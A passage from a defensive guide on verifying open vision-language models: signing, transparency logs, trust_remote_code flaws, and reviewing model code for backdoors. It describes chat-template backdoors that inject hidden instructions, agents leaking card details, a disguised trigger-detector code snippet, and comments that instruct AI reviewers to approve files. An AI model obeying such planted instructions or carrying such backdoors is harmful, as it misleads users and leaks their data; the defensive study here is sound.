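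Some of these files can still be reproduced. Liu and Tsai tried four repositories that disclosed their other inputs. Using only the published information, they reproduced none of the files in Q4_K_M, a common 4-bit format. After supplying two missing details, they reproduced seven of eight compressed files exactly on x86 processors and five of eight on ARM. The first detail was whether the compiler merges a multiplication and an addition into a single step, which changes the rounding. The second, needed only for some models, was the precision chosen for each weight matrix.

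Few users will want to search through compiler settings. They can avoid the problem by downloading a compressed version from the original provider, if it offers one, or by verifying the full-precision files and quantizing those themselves.

### How OpenSSF Model Signing works

A plain list of checksums doesn't show who wrote it. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, worked with Google, NVIDIA, HiddenLayer and others on a standard way to sign such a list. It released the first stable version of the software in April 2025 (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, 2025) and the format in June (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, 2025).

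The software first computes a checksum for every file in the model's folder. It writes these into a manifest, which lists each file path with its checksum. It can split very large files into pieces and process them in parallel.

It then places the manifest in a signed statement that uses in-toto, an existing format for claims about software. One signature covers the whole manifest, so nobody can edit an entry without invalidating the signature. The signature is in a separate file, usually called model.sig, which leaves the model's own files unchanged.

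The provider can sign the files with a conventional private key and give users the matching public key or a certificate. It then has to keep the private key secret for as long as users rely on it, because anyone who steals it can sign anything in the provider's name.

Sigstore, a project for signing open-source software, removes the need for a long-lived key. The signer logs in with a Google, Microsoft or GitHub account, and the software creates a new pair of keys for this one signature. Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, issues a certificate that ties the public key to the account. According to Meiklejohn and colleagues, the certificate typically lasts about ten minutes, and the signer no longer needs the private key after signing. To sign as that person, an attacker would have to take over the account.

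With Sigstore, the software also sends a record of the signature to a public log called Rekor. Anyone can read the log, and its design allows new entries but no deletions or edits. Rekor returns a proof that the entry is there. The proof relies on a Merkle tree, which combines many checksums into one. Suppose the log has four entries with checksums a, b, c and d. It first combines them in pairs, then combines the results:

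root = H(H(a ‖ b) ‖ H(c ‖ d))

To prove that c is in the log, Rekor supplies d and H(a ‖ b). The user's software already has c, so it can calculate the root and compare it with the root that the log's operator published. Doubling the number of entries adds one value to the proof, so a log with a million entries needs about twenty.

To verify a model, the user gives the software the folder, the signature file and the identity of the expected signer. The software checks the signature, the certificate and the log proof, then recomputes the files' checksums and compares them with the manifest. Verification works without an internet connection and, excluding the hashing, took about six milliseconds in tests by Meiklejohn and colleagues.

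Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) explains that verification has no sensible default settings because the software cannot determine which identity to expect. An attacker can create an email account and use it to produce a valid signature, so the user has to know beforehand that, for example, the signature on an IBM Granite model should come from Granite.Preview@ibm.com. If the only source for that address is the model card in the same repository, an impostor could copy the card and substitute another address. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), describes a signature as a claim made by somebody and advises users to decide whether they trust that person or organisation before they check the claim.

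CoSAI also recommends repeating the verification immediately before loading the model. Files can change on a company's own disks after they pass the check at download.

### Files inside and outside the signature

By default, the signature covers everything in the folder except Git's records and the signature file, so it protects provider-supplied code, the configuration and the chat template just as it protects the weights. But the signer can leave files out. An example in Sigstore's documentation omits README.md, which is harmless, and the same setting could exclude a Python file. Users can check which files were signed by reading the manifest.

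*Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes signing only part of a release as common practice among publishers. It studied attacks that change templates and supporting code after the publisher has signed the weights. Signing the complete release and verifying it when the model runs would prevent these attacks, but publishers on open hubs rarely do this because they treat templates and configuration as files to be edited freely.

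Someone may also add a file after the provider has signed. The file isn't in the manifest, so verification normally fails. IBM warns users to check, before verifying its models, that they haven't added, removed or modified anything. Sigstore's *Releases* lists an option, --ignore_unsigned_files, that makes the software accept extra files. This is convenient if a program has left temporary files in the folder, but it also admits a file planted by an attacker. For instance, some programs look for a chat template under a standard file name, so a new template could take effect even though no signed file mentions it.

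Some exceptions may be reasonable. In December 2025, the developer ralphbean (2025) proposed leaving signature and attestation files out of the signed set by default, which would let an outside tester add a signed statement about a model without breaking the provider's signature. This exception is much safer than one for code or templates because these files are not part of the computation.

A provider that corrects a file has to sign the new version. The old signature remains valid for the old files, so a successful check does not show that the model is up to date. A compromised hub could offer an earlier release with a known fault, and all its signatures would still verify. The user would notice only by comparing the revision with the one the provider currently recommends.

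### Who signs their models

Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC Catalog, which it describes as the first major model hub to offer such signatures. Signed models, which include Meta's Llama 3.1, have a badge on their pages. Users verify NGC models with NVIDIA's certificate, so a successful check shows that they have the copy NVIDIA published. They would need Meta's checksums to find out whether NVIDIA's copy of Llama 3.1 matches Meta's release.

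NVIDIA also instructs users to download the model, the signature and the certificate from the same service. Someone who controlled that service might replace all three. A user who saved the certificate earlier, or confirmed it with NVIDIA by another route, would be better protected.

IBM signs its Granite models with Sigstore, partly to gather feedback from users. Hugging Face offers its own method, commit signing, in which a publisher signs each recorded change to a repository with a long-lived key. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite studies from 2023 and 2024 that found commit signing on fewer than 2% of the hub's models. Those studies predate the OpenSSF software, so they don't measure its use. An OpenSSF signature is an ordinary file, so a publisher can upload one to Hugging Face without special support from the hub.

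Adoption of signing could change if NVIDIA buys Hugging Face. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* mentions an expected purchase for $12.93 billion. NVIDIA, which already signs its own catalogue, would then own the largest hub, though other publishers would still have to sign their models or let the hub do it for them.

A user can check whether a VLM is signed by looking in the provider's repository for model.sig or another file ending in .sig. If there is none, Microsoft and NVIDIA advise recording the model's integrity as an open risk. A company that follows this advice will probably record that risk for many models. A missing signature is weak evidence of tampering while so many honest publishers don't sign their models. An attacker who replaces a signed model can also delete the signature, and only a user who knows that the provider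 normally signs would find this suspicious.

### What a public log adds

A signature shows that a provider approved one set of files, but not whether it approved a different set for somebody else. Meiklejohn and colleagues argue that model signatures should therefore go into a public log, where everyone can see them.

Meiklejohn and colleagues follow the precedent of Certificate Transparency, which grew out of the 2011 hack of DigiNotar, a company that issued digital certificates for websites. Public logs now record these certificates, so a website's owner can discover one that somebody else obtained in the site's name, though the logs don't prevent this. The researchers also aim for detection, because they think prevention is unrealistic for models, given that many attacks rely on stolen access tokens or misleading names.

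They consider the objections that tools for AI models are still changing too quickly and that any workable solution would add too much overhead. They reply to the first that hubs could handle the signing, so the underlying tools would not have to change. Their timings are a good answer to the second, since signing and logging added only about half a second to the time needed for hashing. The effort of watching the log is harder to measure, but someone has to do it to notice the entry left by an attacker who takes over an honest provider's account. Sigstore advises signers to monitor the log for signatures they did not make, and was still developing a tool for this in October 2025.

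A dishonest provider will not report itself, but the log helps in two other ways. First, it provides lasting evidence. Suppose a provider releases a model with a backdoor, then replaces it with a clean version when people become suspicious. It could delete the old revision and claim that any surviving copies were forgeries. The signature already makes this denial difficult, and the log entry adds a public record of when the signature existed. The provider cannot withdraw this record. The log does not store the model, so someone must have kept the original files and the signature file to show what the provider signed.

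The second is detecting when a provider sends different versions to different users. Suppose the provider gives the public a clean model but sends one company an altered copy with the same name and version number. Both signatures are valid, and the company's own checks succeed. If the company requires proof that its copy's signature is in the log, the provider has to record the altered copy too. Anyone who searches the log for that provider's identity can then find two entries for what should be one release.

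This works only if users reject signatures that have no log proof, because the OpenSSF format also accepts ordinary keys that leave no public record. The log's operator must also show everyone the same log, and someone must recognise the second entry as suspicious, which is difficult when a provider publishes many models and corrects them often. If the provider gives everyone the same altered code, there is no second version to find, and the log entry matches every user's copy.

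## Running the weights without the provider's code

Checksums cannot expose an extra operation that the provider included in its first release. A user can avoid such an operation, even without finding it, by loading the weights into a reference implementation instead of running the provider's Python files. This works because the weights are only numbers, and the code that reads them determines which operations use them.

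Running the weights without the provider's code works best against repackagers. Qwen3-VL runs on code that is already in the Transformers library, so a repackager should explain why a copy needs permission to run its own Python files. A user who refuses permission keeps all the functionality of Qwen's own release.

### Loading the weights

1. Check that a maintained library has its own code for the architecture.
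2. Download the weights as safetensors files and leave out any Python files.
3. Read the configuration before loading anything.
4. Update the library and set trust_remote_code to False.
5. Load the weights and look into every missing, unexpected or wrongly sized tensor.
6. Do all of this in an isolated process.

The configuration file names the architecture, and the Transformers documentation shows whether the library supports it. An auto_map entry means the repository has its own code, but Transformers may have a version too. If so, the library uses its own version unless the user has turned trust_remote_code on. Setting the option to False is better than leaving it unset, because Transformers may otherwise prompt the user for permission to run the repository's code during loading, and a user in a hurry may agree.

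Older pickle files are best avoided. PyTorch, which Transformers runs on, has a setting meant to load them safely, but Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection* cites a flaw from April 2025 that let a crafted file run code with this setting on. Converting the file to another format first can be just as dangerous. Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) Hugging Face Transformers HuBERT convert_config Code Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) describes a flaw that let a malicious file run code while Transformers was converting it. If a provider offers only pickle files, the conversion should be done on an isolated machine.

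Pluto Security also advises rejecting configuration files with unexpected fields that begin with an underscore, which Python programmers use to mark internal settings. Ordinary values, such as the number of layers and which encoder layer to read, also need checking against the technical report or the original provider's file. The automatic loader in Transformers builds whichever architecture the configuration names, so it is safer to name the expected model class in the loading command.

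A tensor is a named block of numbers in the weight file. The library's code expects a particular set of names and sizes, so a mismatch can reveal a change to the model. Suppose a repackager added a steering vector to LLaVA and stored it in the weight file. The library's LLaVA code has no operation that uses this vector, so it reports an unexpected tensor and runs the model without it. If the repackager had replaced a standard layer with a different one, the library would report the standard layer's tensors as missing and fill them with random numbers, which would probably ruin the model's answers.

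Transformers normally continues after such mismatches and prints a warning. The option output_loading_info returns the full lists. Some entries are harmless. For example, many language models use the same matrix to encode input words and to score the next one, so the file may contain it only once. An attacker can also write the steering vector into the Python code. The lists are then empty, but running the weights without that code also removes the vector.

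Pluto Security recommends running the model in a container with no passwords or access keys, no outgoing network connections and little access to files. This protects the computer if something in the model does run code. A container doesn't stop a changed model from giving altered answers, because the computation is the same inside it.

### Models with and without built-in support

Whether a VLM needs its provider's code can depend on which copy the user downloads. InternVL3 comes from the research group OpenGVLab, and InternVL's own guide loads it with trust_remote_code turned on, which lets the provider's code run. Hugging Face's *InternVL* dates the model's release to 14 April 2025 and its addition to Transformers to 18 April. OpenGVLab also publishes a converted copy, *InternVL3-8B-hf*, which runs on Transformers' own code. Someone who picks the repository without "-hf" in its name therefore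 runs the provider's code unnecessarily. The same is true of the newer InternVL3.5, since the instructions in OpenGVLab's *InternVL3_5-8B* still turn the setting on.

MiniCPM-V is a family of small VLMs from OpenBMB. The instructions in OpenBMB's *MiniCPM-V-4_5* use trust_remote_code, but the newer *MiniCPM-V-4.6* loads without it. vLLM has its own model code for the older MiniCPM-V 2.6, which also covers version 4.5. That code may not replace everything in the repository, because the configuration and image processor can have their own Python files. The user can check whether the model still needs the repository's code by loading it in vLLM with remote code turned off.

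Microsoft released Phi-3.5-vision in 2024 with its own modeling files. Libraries often add support for a model after its release, so checking the current versions of Transformers and vLLM first may avoid the need to run those files.

### How many repositories contain code

Siddiq and colleagues counted the repositories with custom code on five hubs and ran four scanning tools on that code. The table's last four columns give the share of these repositories in which each tool found something.

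| Hub | Repositories | With custom code | Bandit | Semgrep | CodeQL | YARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 2,107,935 | 36,697 (1.74%) | 7.70% | 4.60% | 5.16% | 6.98% |
| OpenCSG | 192,556 | 6,165 (3.20%) | 31.92% | 4.54% | 0.50% | 0.39% |
| ModelScope | 68,736 | 3,193 (4.65%) | 6.73% | 15.94% | 5.04% | 6.26% |
| OpenMMLab | 16 | 16 (100%) | 75.00% | 12.50% | None | 75.00% |
| PyTorch Hub | 26 | 26 (100%) | 46.15% | 38.46% | None | 11.53% |

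The total is 46,097 repositories, or about 2% of those on the five hubs. Fewer models probably need custom code. Siddiq and colleagues counted every repository on OpenMMLab. On the other four hubs, they counted any repository with a custom-code tag or certain Python file names, even if a library also supported the model. OpenCSG also copied thousands of repositories from elsewhere in 2024, so some models probably appear twice. Users therefore lose nothing by refusing provider-supplied code for most downloads.

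Siddiq and colleagues traced which of the 128,487 Python files in the repositories could run while a model loads, and kept 67,009. Bandit, Semgrep and CodeQL look for insecure programming. Most of Bandit's findings on Hugging Face were assert statements, a common way to check for programming errors and usually a minor issue. The second most common were hard-coded passwords. Many of these are probably false alarms, because Bandit treats the word "token" in a variable name as a sign of a password, and language-model code uses that word often. Semgrep's findings were more serious and mostly concerned unsafe loading of pickle files and running text as code. More than 95% of CodeQL's alerts came from a single rule about comparing secrets.

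YARA scans for known malware, but 83% of its matches on Hugging Face were for a 3D file format. Siddiq and colleagues do not treat the matches as clear evidence of malware. None of the four tools checks whether a model computes what its description says. A model with an architectural backdoor could therefore pass all four scans, and a harmless one could fail because its code contains an assert statement.

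The hubs' own protections varied when the researchers checked them in October 2025. Hugging Face scanned every upload for malware, dangerous pickle files and leaked passwords. Its verified badges confirm an organisation's identity, not that anyone has audited the code. OpenMMLab's maintainers reviewed every contribution, which is easier with 16 repositories than with two million. OpenCSG, ModelScope and PyTorch Hub had no documented scanning. PyTorch Hub prompted users to confirm that they trusted a repository, and ModelScope warned them only after the download. None of the five hubs ran custom code in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits the damage code can do.

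Siddiq and colleagues also read 612 online discussions about the permission settings. Some developers thought that trust_remote_code only allowed the library to read a model's descriptive data. Others confused it with pinning the model to a specific revision. Some understood the risk and copied or edited repositories by hand to avoid turning it on.

### Flaws in the refusal setting

In 2026, researchers disclosed several flaws in the protection that trust_remote_code is meant to give. The table lists the flaws by their numbers in CVE, a public catalogue of software flaws. Diffusers is Hugging Face's library for image generators such as Stable Diffusion and FLUX.

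| Flaw | Library | Cause | Affected versions | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-4372 | Transformers | A configuration field could name outside code to run | 4.56.0 to 5.2.x, with an optional package | 5.3.0 |
| CVE-2026-5241 | Transformers | The configuration could override the user's refusal | 4.53.0 up to 5.5.0 | 5.5.0 |
| CVE-2026-44513 | Diffusers | The check ran during download, not when code loaded | All before 0.38.0 | 0.38.0 |
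| CVE-2026-44827 | Diffusers | The check and the loader interpreted an empty setting differently | Before 0.38.0 | 0.38.0 |
| CVE-2026-80047 (VU#456290) | Transformers | The library saved a code file before asking for consent | 4.57.0 to 5.16.1 | 5.17.0 |

Pluto Security found the first flaw. The Transformers library can download faster replacement code for attention, one of the main operations in a language model. If the user had installed an optional package called kernels, a malicious configuration file could choose where this code came from, and the library would run it without the user's permission. The fix stops configuration files from choosing the source, and the library now requires permission unless the code comes from an official Hugging Face collection. OSV's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source flaws, lists every version before 5.3.0 as affected, but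 Pluto Security traced the vulnerable code back to version 4.56.0.

Pluto Security counted about 232 million downloads of vulnerable versions while the flaw was open. Far fewer machines were at risk, since the kernels package had only about 1.7 million downloads in the same period. The delay in telling users is more worrying. Hugging Face released the fix on 4 March 2026 and listed it among routine changes in the release notes. The catalogue entry appeared 81 days later, so a company that relied on published advisories would have had no reason to update urgently before then.

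CVE-2026-5241 concerns LightGlue, a model that matches points between pictures and can load a second model inside itself. When loading the second model, Transformers took the permission setting from the downloaded configuration instead of from the user. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-5241* gives the range of affected versions shown in the table. OSV's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026) lists only version 5.2.0, so someone who relied on it could wrongly conclude that 5.3.0 was safe. According to ZeroPath's *Quick Look* (2026), an AI-generated analysis, the developers also added an automatic test that flags built-in models relying on remote code.

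The Diffusers flaws arose because one part of the library checked for custom code and another part loaded it. OSV's *GHSA-98h9-4798-4q5v* (2026) explains that loading a model from a local folder skipped the download step, which included the check. The fix moved the check to the function that loads every code file. In the second flaw, described in Debian's *CVE-2026-44827*, the check ran but missed a file that the loader then executed.

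Zaban and Shani (2026), in *FaceHugger*, describe a third Diffusers flaw, CVE-2026-45804. The library checked the configuration and then fetched the remaining files in a separate request. An attacker who changed the repository between the two requests could get unchecked code onto the user's machine. The gap lasted about 0.3 seconds in their tests, so the attack would affect only a few of a popular model's users. Pinning the revision prevents the attack because both requests then return the same version. Zaban and Shani found a similar weakness in Transformers that affects people who have already agreed to run a repository's code. Transformers may fetch newer code than the version it checked, and it prints a warning but runs the code anyway.

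The last flaw in the table is milder because it saves a file without running it. CERT/CC, which coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, warns that the file could run later, when the user loads a model they trust. In a statement published with the warning, Hugging Face replies that each saved file's location includes the identifier of its exact revision, so the file cannot be loaded with another model by mistake. Hugging Face rates the flaw 4.3 out of 10, while the US cybersecurity agency CISA rates it 7.8. Hugging Face has the better argument unless somebody shows that the file can run later, which it has invited the person who reported the flaw to do.

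Updating to Transformers 5.17.0 and Diffusers 0.38.0 or later fixes the five flaws in the table, but there may be unreported ones. Leaving out the Python files and blocking the network also protect against some such flaws. As their finders describe them, both Transformers flaws that let attackers run code required fetching that code from a second repository, which is impossible without a network connection. Some of the Diffusers attacks used Python files in the model's own folder, so they would fail without those files.

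### What the provider still controls

A reference implementation replaces only the code. The weights, tokenizer and image-processor settings still come from the provider or repackager. The weights may contain a backdoor. An edited tokenizer could turn a particular word into tokens that mean something else to the model, and the image-processor settings could crop the edge off a scanned document before it reaches the encoder.

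The chat template offers an attacker the most freedom because it is a program. Fogel and colleagues added fewer than ten lines to each model's template. The new lines search the user's latest message for a trigger phrase and, if it appears, insert a hidden instruction at the start of the prompt. Otherwise the template produces exactly the same text as the original.

The experiment covered eighteen language models from seven families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Each model answered 500 factual questions with both a clean and an altered template, and with and without the trigger phrase "please answer precisely". The altered template contained a hidden instruction to give plausible but wrong answers when the trigger appeared. Average accuracy fell from 89.6% with the clean template and no trigger to 14.8% with the altered template and the trigger. The trigger alone and the altered template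 alone changed accuracy by an average of only 1.7 percentage points. Many of the wrong answers were hard to spot. In one example, the model said that Nikola Tesla's father wanted him to become a doctor, when his father actually wanted him to become a priest.

In a second test, the instruction was to include a web address chosen by the attacker. The models did so about 90% of the time when the address was visible, 81% when it was in a hidden comment and 67% when it was encoded. The paper's headline figure of more than 80% therefore does not apply to the encoded version. Success rates differed by less than 5% on average when the tests were repeated with three models in four programs for running them, including vLLM. Using a different reference implementation does not protect against the attack if it runs the same template.

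The attack can do more damage when the model controls other software. Fogel and colleagues tested an altered model in a shopping agent that uses a web browser on the user's behalf. In all four trials with the trigger, the agent sent the customer's card details to the attacker and then completed the purchase normally. It sent nothing to the attacker in three trials without the trigger. These samples are small, but the researchers also ran 3,868 trials on two standard agent benchmarks. On one benchmark, the attack succeeded in 61% of triggered trials with Mistral-8B, 69% with GPT-OSS-20B and 19% with Qwen3-8B. Qwen often worked only on the user's task or reached its token limit while reasoning, so its lower rate is not evidence that it resists the attack.

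Defences against malicious text in emails and web pages barely helped, because the template adds its instruction before the agent reads that text. One defence reduced the attack's success rate on Mistral-8B from 83% to 36%, but with it in place the agent failed every legitimate task.

None of the eighteen models was a VLM, so success rates for VLMs could differ. The method should still work, since a VLM's template also assembles text that the language model reads. Hugging Face's scanners did not flag the altered files. Attackers have since used the technique, and 黃 reports that three of the malicious models found in November 2026 gave agents false system commands when a message contained certain words.

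Templates are short enough to check, and Fogel and colleagues recommend comparing the downloaded template line by line with the original provider's. Honest repackagers also make changes, so someone has to read the differences. A scanner that looks for suspicious combinations of instructions would have caught two of the researchers' altered templates, but an attacker could encode the trigger to avoid detection.

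These comparisons cannot help if the original provider wrote the malicious lines. For a model with a simple format, such as LLaVA, the user can replace the provider's template with one written from the published description. With a more complicated template, the user can save the text it produces during real use. Any hidden instruction will be readable in that text once somebody has used the trigger.

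### How independent the library's code is

A new architecture may have no reference implementation at release. InternVL3 users waited only four days for one, but other models take much longer or never get one. Someone who needs the model immediately has to review the provider's code or run it unread in isolation, and isolation does not prevent the code from changing the model's answers.

The provider may also have written the library's version. Hugging Face's *MiniCPM-V* credits the code for MiniCPM-V 4.6 to OpenBMB, the group that trained the model, so loading that model without remote code still means running OpenBMB's code. This is better than running files straight from the repository, because the library's maintainers have examined and accepted the code, and the provider cannot replace it without another review. But the protection depends on reviewers catching any backdoor, and most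 reviewers in the studies by Briglia and colleagues and Langford and colleagues missed the backdoors.

Code written by an outside developer is not necessarily independent of the provider's code. When a technical report leaves out details, the developer has to copy them from the provider's code, and could copy a hidden operation believing the model needs it. A library's public change history usually shows who contributed the code and who approved it. If the developer worked from the provider's files, agreement between the two versions is weaker evidence that the computation matches the published description.

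## Reviewing the model code

If a model has no reference implementation, somebody has to read the provider's code. A review is also worthwhile when the provider wrote the library's implementation, or when a repackager has changed a Python file and given a plausible reason. The reviewer must confirm that every operation in the code belongs to the architecture the provider describes, which differs from looking for malware.

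### How to review a modeling file

1. Find the nearest trusted version of the code and compare the two line by line.
2. Write down a reason for every difference.
3. Follow the token identifiers and the raw image through the code, and note every operation that reads them.
4. List every stored constant and find out what it is for and where its value comes from.
5. Search for letters from other alphabets in the names of variables.
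6. Do the same for every other Python file that the model uses.

A new VLM usually combines a known kind of language model with a known kind of image encoder, so the nearest trusted version of its code may be two or three separate files. For a repackager's copy, the nearest trusted version is the original provider's file.

Most differences between the code and the published design will be harmless. Langford and colleagues note that even the ResNet18 code on PyTorch's own hub differs from its published design in some details. A reviewer can accept a difference that the technical report describes, or one that only renames or rearranges things. If nobody can explain a line, the reviewer can delete it and run the model on ordinary inputs. If the answers stay the same, the line may be a dormant backdoor, because removing a working part of the model normally changes them. The line may also be harmless,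 for instance because the model uses it only in training, but it still needs an explanation.

LLaVA's code uses the token identifiers to look up word vectors and find the positions reserved for the image. Later layers work on hidden states, so a layer that also receives the token identifiers is unusual. The raw image should go only to the image encoder. Langford and colleagues recommend tracing data through the model in this way because an attacker who cannot predict the user's weights can rely only on the raw input, the final output and the results of any layers with frozen weights.

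A finished VLM is harder to check this way. The provider knows the weights and can work out what the hidden states represent, so a detector could read a hidden state in the middle of the model without using the token identifiers. The reviewer should therefore also look for several operations in a row that have no learned weights. Langford and colleagues suggest banning such sequences except for approved ones such as Mish, a legitimate function composed of simpler functions.

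The twelve types of backdoor are not a complete checklist. Küchler and colleagues report that their own backdoors, which mix data between requests in the same batch, do not fit any of them. On a shared server, any operation that moves values from one request to another therefore also needs a justification.

### A disguised trigger detector

The altered line in the earlier checksum example compared each token with the number 1967, which is easy to spot. Briglia and colleagues avoided an explicit comparison for this reason and used ordinary mathematical functions. With less revealing names than theirs, the code could look like this:

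```
gate = torch.sigmoid(100 * (0.5 - abs(input_ids - self.ref))).max()
hidden = layer(hidden) + self.bias * gate
```

The sigmoid function turns large positive numbers into almost exactly 1 and large negative numbers into almost exactly 0. If `self.ref` contains 1967, the sigmoid's input for token 1967 is 100 × (0.5 − 0) = 50, and its output is about 1. For token 1968, the input is 100 × (0.5 − 1) = −50, and the output is about 2 × 10⁻²². The last step takes the largest output in the prompt, so a single occurrence of the trigger makes the final result about 1.

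A comparison with the trusted version shows that both lines are new, although the names look normal because neural networks often contain gates and biases. Tracing the inputs shows a layer that reads token identifiers. The list of constants now includes `ref` and `bias`. In Briglia and colleagues' code, the corresponding constants start as blocks of zeros, and loading the model replaces them with the real values from the weight file. A reviewer therefore has to inspect the loaded values as well as the code.

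Legitimate constants usually have a traceable origin. Participants in Langford and colleagues' study often suspected the lines in one model that multiplied the first colour channel by 0.229/0.5 and added (0.485 − 0.5)/0.5. The numbers 0.485 and 0.229 are the average and standard deviation of red values in ImageNet, and the code converts pictures from one colour scale to another. A steering vector cannot be derived from published numbers. The provider could call it a learned bias, but would then have to explain why the technical report does not describe one.

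Unexplained numbers are also common in code written in good faith. Langford and colleagues cite an implementation of MobileNetV3, a compact image classifier, that contains fifteen rows of hard-coded settings. They expect such numbers to become more common as developers use automated searches to design models for particular hardware.

Searching the model code for non-Latin letters takes seconds and can reveal variables whose names only look identical. In another of the altered models, some variables that appeared to be named "x" used Cyrillic or Coptic letters instead, so what looked like one variable was several with different values. The code editor displayed a warning, but only one of six reviewers identified the backdoor.

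### Two tests of human reviewers

Langford and colleagues recruited 11 people from a university computer science department: five undergraduates, one graduate and five PhD candidates in fields related to machine learning. In the first part of the study, participants compared pairs of image classifiers. They had one minute to read each model's code before choosing between them, and did not know that the study was about backdoors. One of the two models had a backdoor in 36 comparisons, and participants preferred that model in 12 of them (33%).

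This figure is weak evidence about backdoors because the two models in each pair had different architectures. For example, participants preferred a clean ResNet to an altered AlexNet by seven to three. They gave reasons such as simplicity, coding style and familiarity, and might have made the same choices if both models had been clean.

In the second part, participants knew that a model might contain a backdoor and had two minutes to point out anything suspicious. They identified the backdoor in 11 of 30 reviews of altered models, or 37%. The paper gives the total as 10, but its percentage and individual results both match 11.

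| Altered model | Reviews | Backdoor identified |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 6 | 4 |
| EfficientNetV2 | 5 | 4 |
| GoogLeNet | 8 | 1 |
| Swin Transformer | 6 | 1 |
| MobileNetV2 | 4 | 1 |
| AlexNet | 1 | 0 |

Two models account for eight of the 11 successes. Participants identified the backdoor in only three of 19 reviews of the other four models, so the overall success rate depends heavily on which models they reviewed.

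Participants also suspected something in 10 of 25 reviews of clean models. They most often suspected a standard routine that downloads trained weights from a web link. When they identified a real backdoor, they had little confidence in the finding about half the time. A reviewer's vague suspicion is therefore weak evidence that a model has a backdoor.

These results come from the 2024 preprint. The conference version by Langford and colleagues evidently still includes the study, since Briglia and colleagues cite that version for the same two-part procedure and small sample, but anyone quoting the 37% as a conference result should check the figure there. Childress and colleagues attribute the 37% to "professional reviewers", although at least ten of the preprint's 11 participants were students.

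Briglia and colleagues adapted the procedure to VLMs. They recruited 14 machine-learning practitioners: ten PhD students, one master's student and three people from industry. Each participant received four modeling files, one clean and one altered for each of Qwen3-VL and BLIP. The change affected about 1% to 1.5% of each altered file and matched the style of the surrounding code.

Participants first had 15 minutes to read the files and choose which version of each model they preferred. They were not warned about backdoors. Eight of the 14 preferred the altered Qwen3-VL file, and ten preferred the altered BLIP file. Participants mentioned coding style, the arrangement of imports and what looked like extra features, but nobody raised a security concern.

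The researchers then told participants that a file might contain a backdoor, described in general terms how it would behave, and gave them five more minutes. One person found the backdoor in Qwen3-VL, and nobody found the one in BLIP. Several people picked out harmless code instead.

The preferences do not show that people find altered code more attractive. If all 14 participants had chosen by tossing a coin, ten or more would have picked the altered BLIP file about 9% of the time. The detection result is more informative but still imprecise, because one success among 14 people is consistent with a true detection rate anywhere from less than 1% to about a third.

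### How far the results apply to a real review

Both studies are good evidence against relying on a quick, unguided reading, but neither tested a careful comparison with a trusted version. Langford and colleagues' participants had no clean copy of the altered model. Briglia and colleagues' participants had both the clean and altered copies but did not know which one to trust, and the researchers do not report whether anyone used a program to compare them. A program can do this in seconds, and if 1% to 1.5% of a 1,500-line file had changed, a reviewer would have 15 to 23 lines to explain.

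Participants also had only five minutes for four files, or 75 seconds each, while a company about to deploy a model could spend days on the review. In other ways their task was easier than a real reviewer's, because they already had the right files and, in the second part, knew what kind of change to look for. A real user may have to search a whole repository, the Transformers library and every other package that the model loads.

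A reviewer with a trusted version and plenty of time would probably do much better than one in 14, but neither study measured how much better. Review is less likely to succeed for a new architecture with no close relative, which is also when the user needs it most. Nearly every line is new, so the reviewer is in much the same position as Langford and colleagues' participants.

### AI reviewers

In January 2024, Langford and colleagues gave the six altered models from their study to two chatbots, GPT-3.5 and Google's Bard, using three prompts. The first asked whether anything was suspicious, the second asked the chatbot to identify a backdoor, and the third added a definition and an example. Bard identified the backdoor in three of the six models with each of the first two prompts. With the third, it identified two and refused to answer twice. GPT-3.5 found almost nothing. It pointed out the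 look-alike letters once, but suggested they might be a typing error.

The abstract's conclusion that language models are better than people at detecting these backdoors was true only of Bard, and by a small margin. Bard's best result was three out of six, while the human rate of 37% would be about two out of six. The researchers did not give the chatbots any clean models, so the false-alarm rate is unknown, but they mention that Bard often pointed to harmless components.

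The two chatbots are now obsolete, and current models are far better at reading code, so the 2024 test is a poor guide to what an AI reviewer can do today. To test a current reviewer, users can take several clean modeling files, add different trigger detectors to copies of some of them, and submit all the files in random order. This will give a detection rate and a false-alarm rate for that reviewer.

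An AI reviewer should also get the trusted version, with instructions to explain every difference, because asking whether anything looks suspicious tends to produce vague answers. Running the review once with the comments removed is also sensible, because a dishonest provider could use comments to give false explanations or even to instruct the AI reviewer to approve the file.

### Why security scanners miss hidden tensor operations

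An ordinary backdoor acts on the computer that runs it. In 2011, for example, attackers altered vsFTPd, a file-transfer program, so that anyone who entered ":)" as a user name could control the machine remotely. Programs open files, start other programs and use the network by making requests to the operating system, known as system calls. Security scanners look for code that makes these requests unexpectedly or loads files unsafely.

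An architectural backdoor only has to change some numbers, for example by adding a steering vector. A VLM already performs billions of additions for each answer, so adding the vector does not require any system call that the clean model would not make.

System calls are useful for finding ordinary backdoors but do not help here, and a recent tool illustrates both points. *Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) describes LILY, which compares a new version of a program with the previous one. LILY generates large numbers of inputs for ten minutes (fuzzing) and records which kinds of system call each input causes. It raises an alarm if an input causes a combination that is outside the new version's normal behaviour and that the old version does not produce for the same input. It then identifies the changed lines responsible.

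In tests on 13 open-source projects, LILY caught an average of 90% of backdoors in individual code changes and 83% of those in complete releases. Its false-alarm rates were 0.2% and 4.3%, respectively. Even when a release changed millions of lines, LILY left fewer than a dozen for a person to read.

The false-alarm rate matters as much as the detection rate when backdoors are rare. If one release in 1,000 has a backdoor, checking all 1,000 at these rates would produce about 43 false alarms and, most likely, one correct detection, and someone would have to investigate every alarm.

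Kokkonis and colleagues assume that any meaningful backdoor must make system calls. This is reasonable for the conventional programs they tested, but not for a VLM, which can do harm by giving a wrong answer. Fuzzing would also have trouble finding the trigger. The fuzzer keeps an input if it makes the program take a new path through its code, then modifies that input to find more paths. The disguised detector above follows the same path for every token, so the path would not indicate whether an input was close to the trigger.

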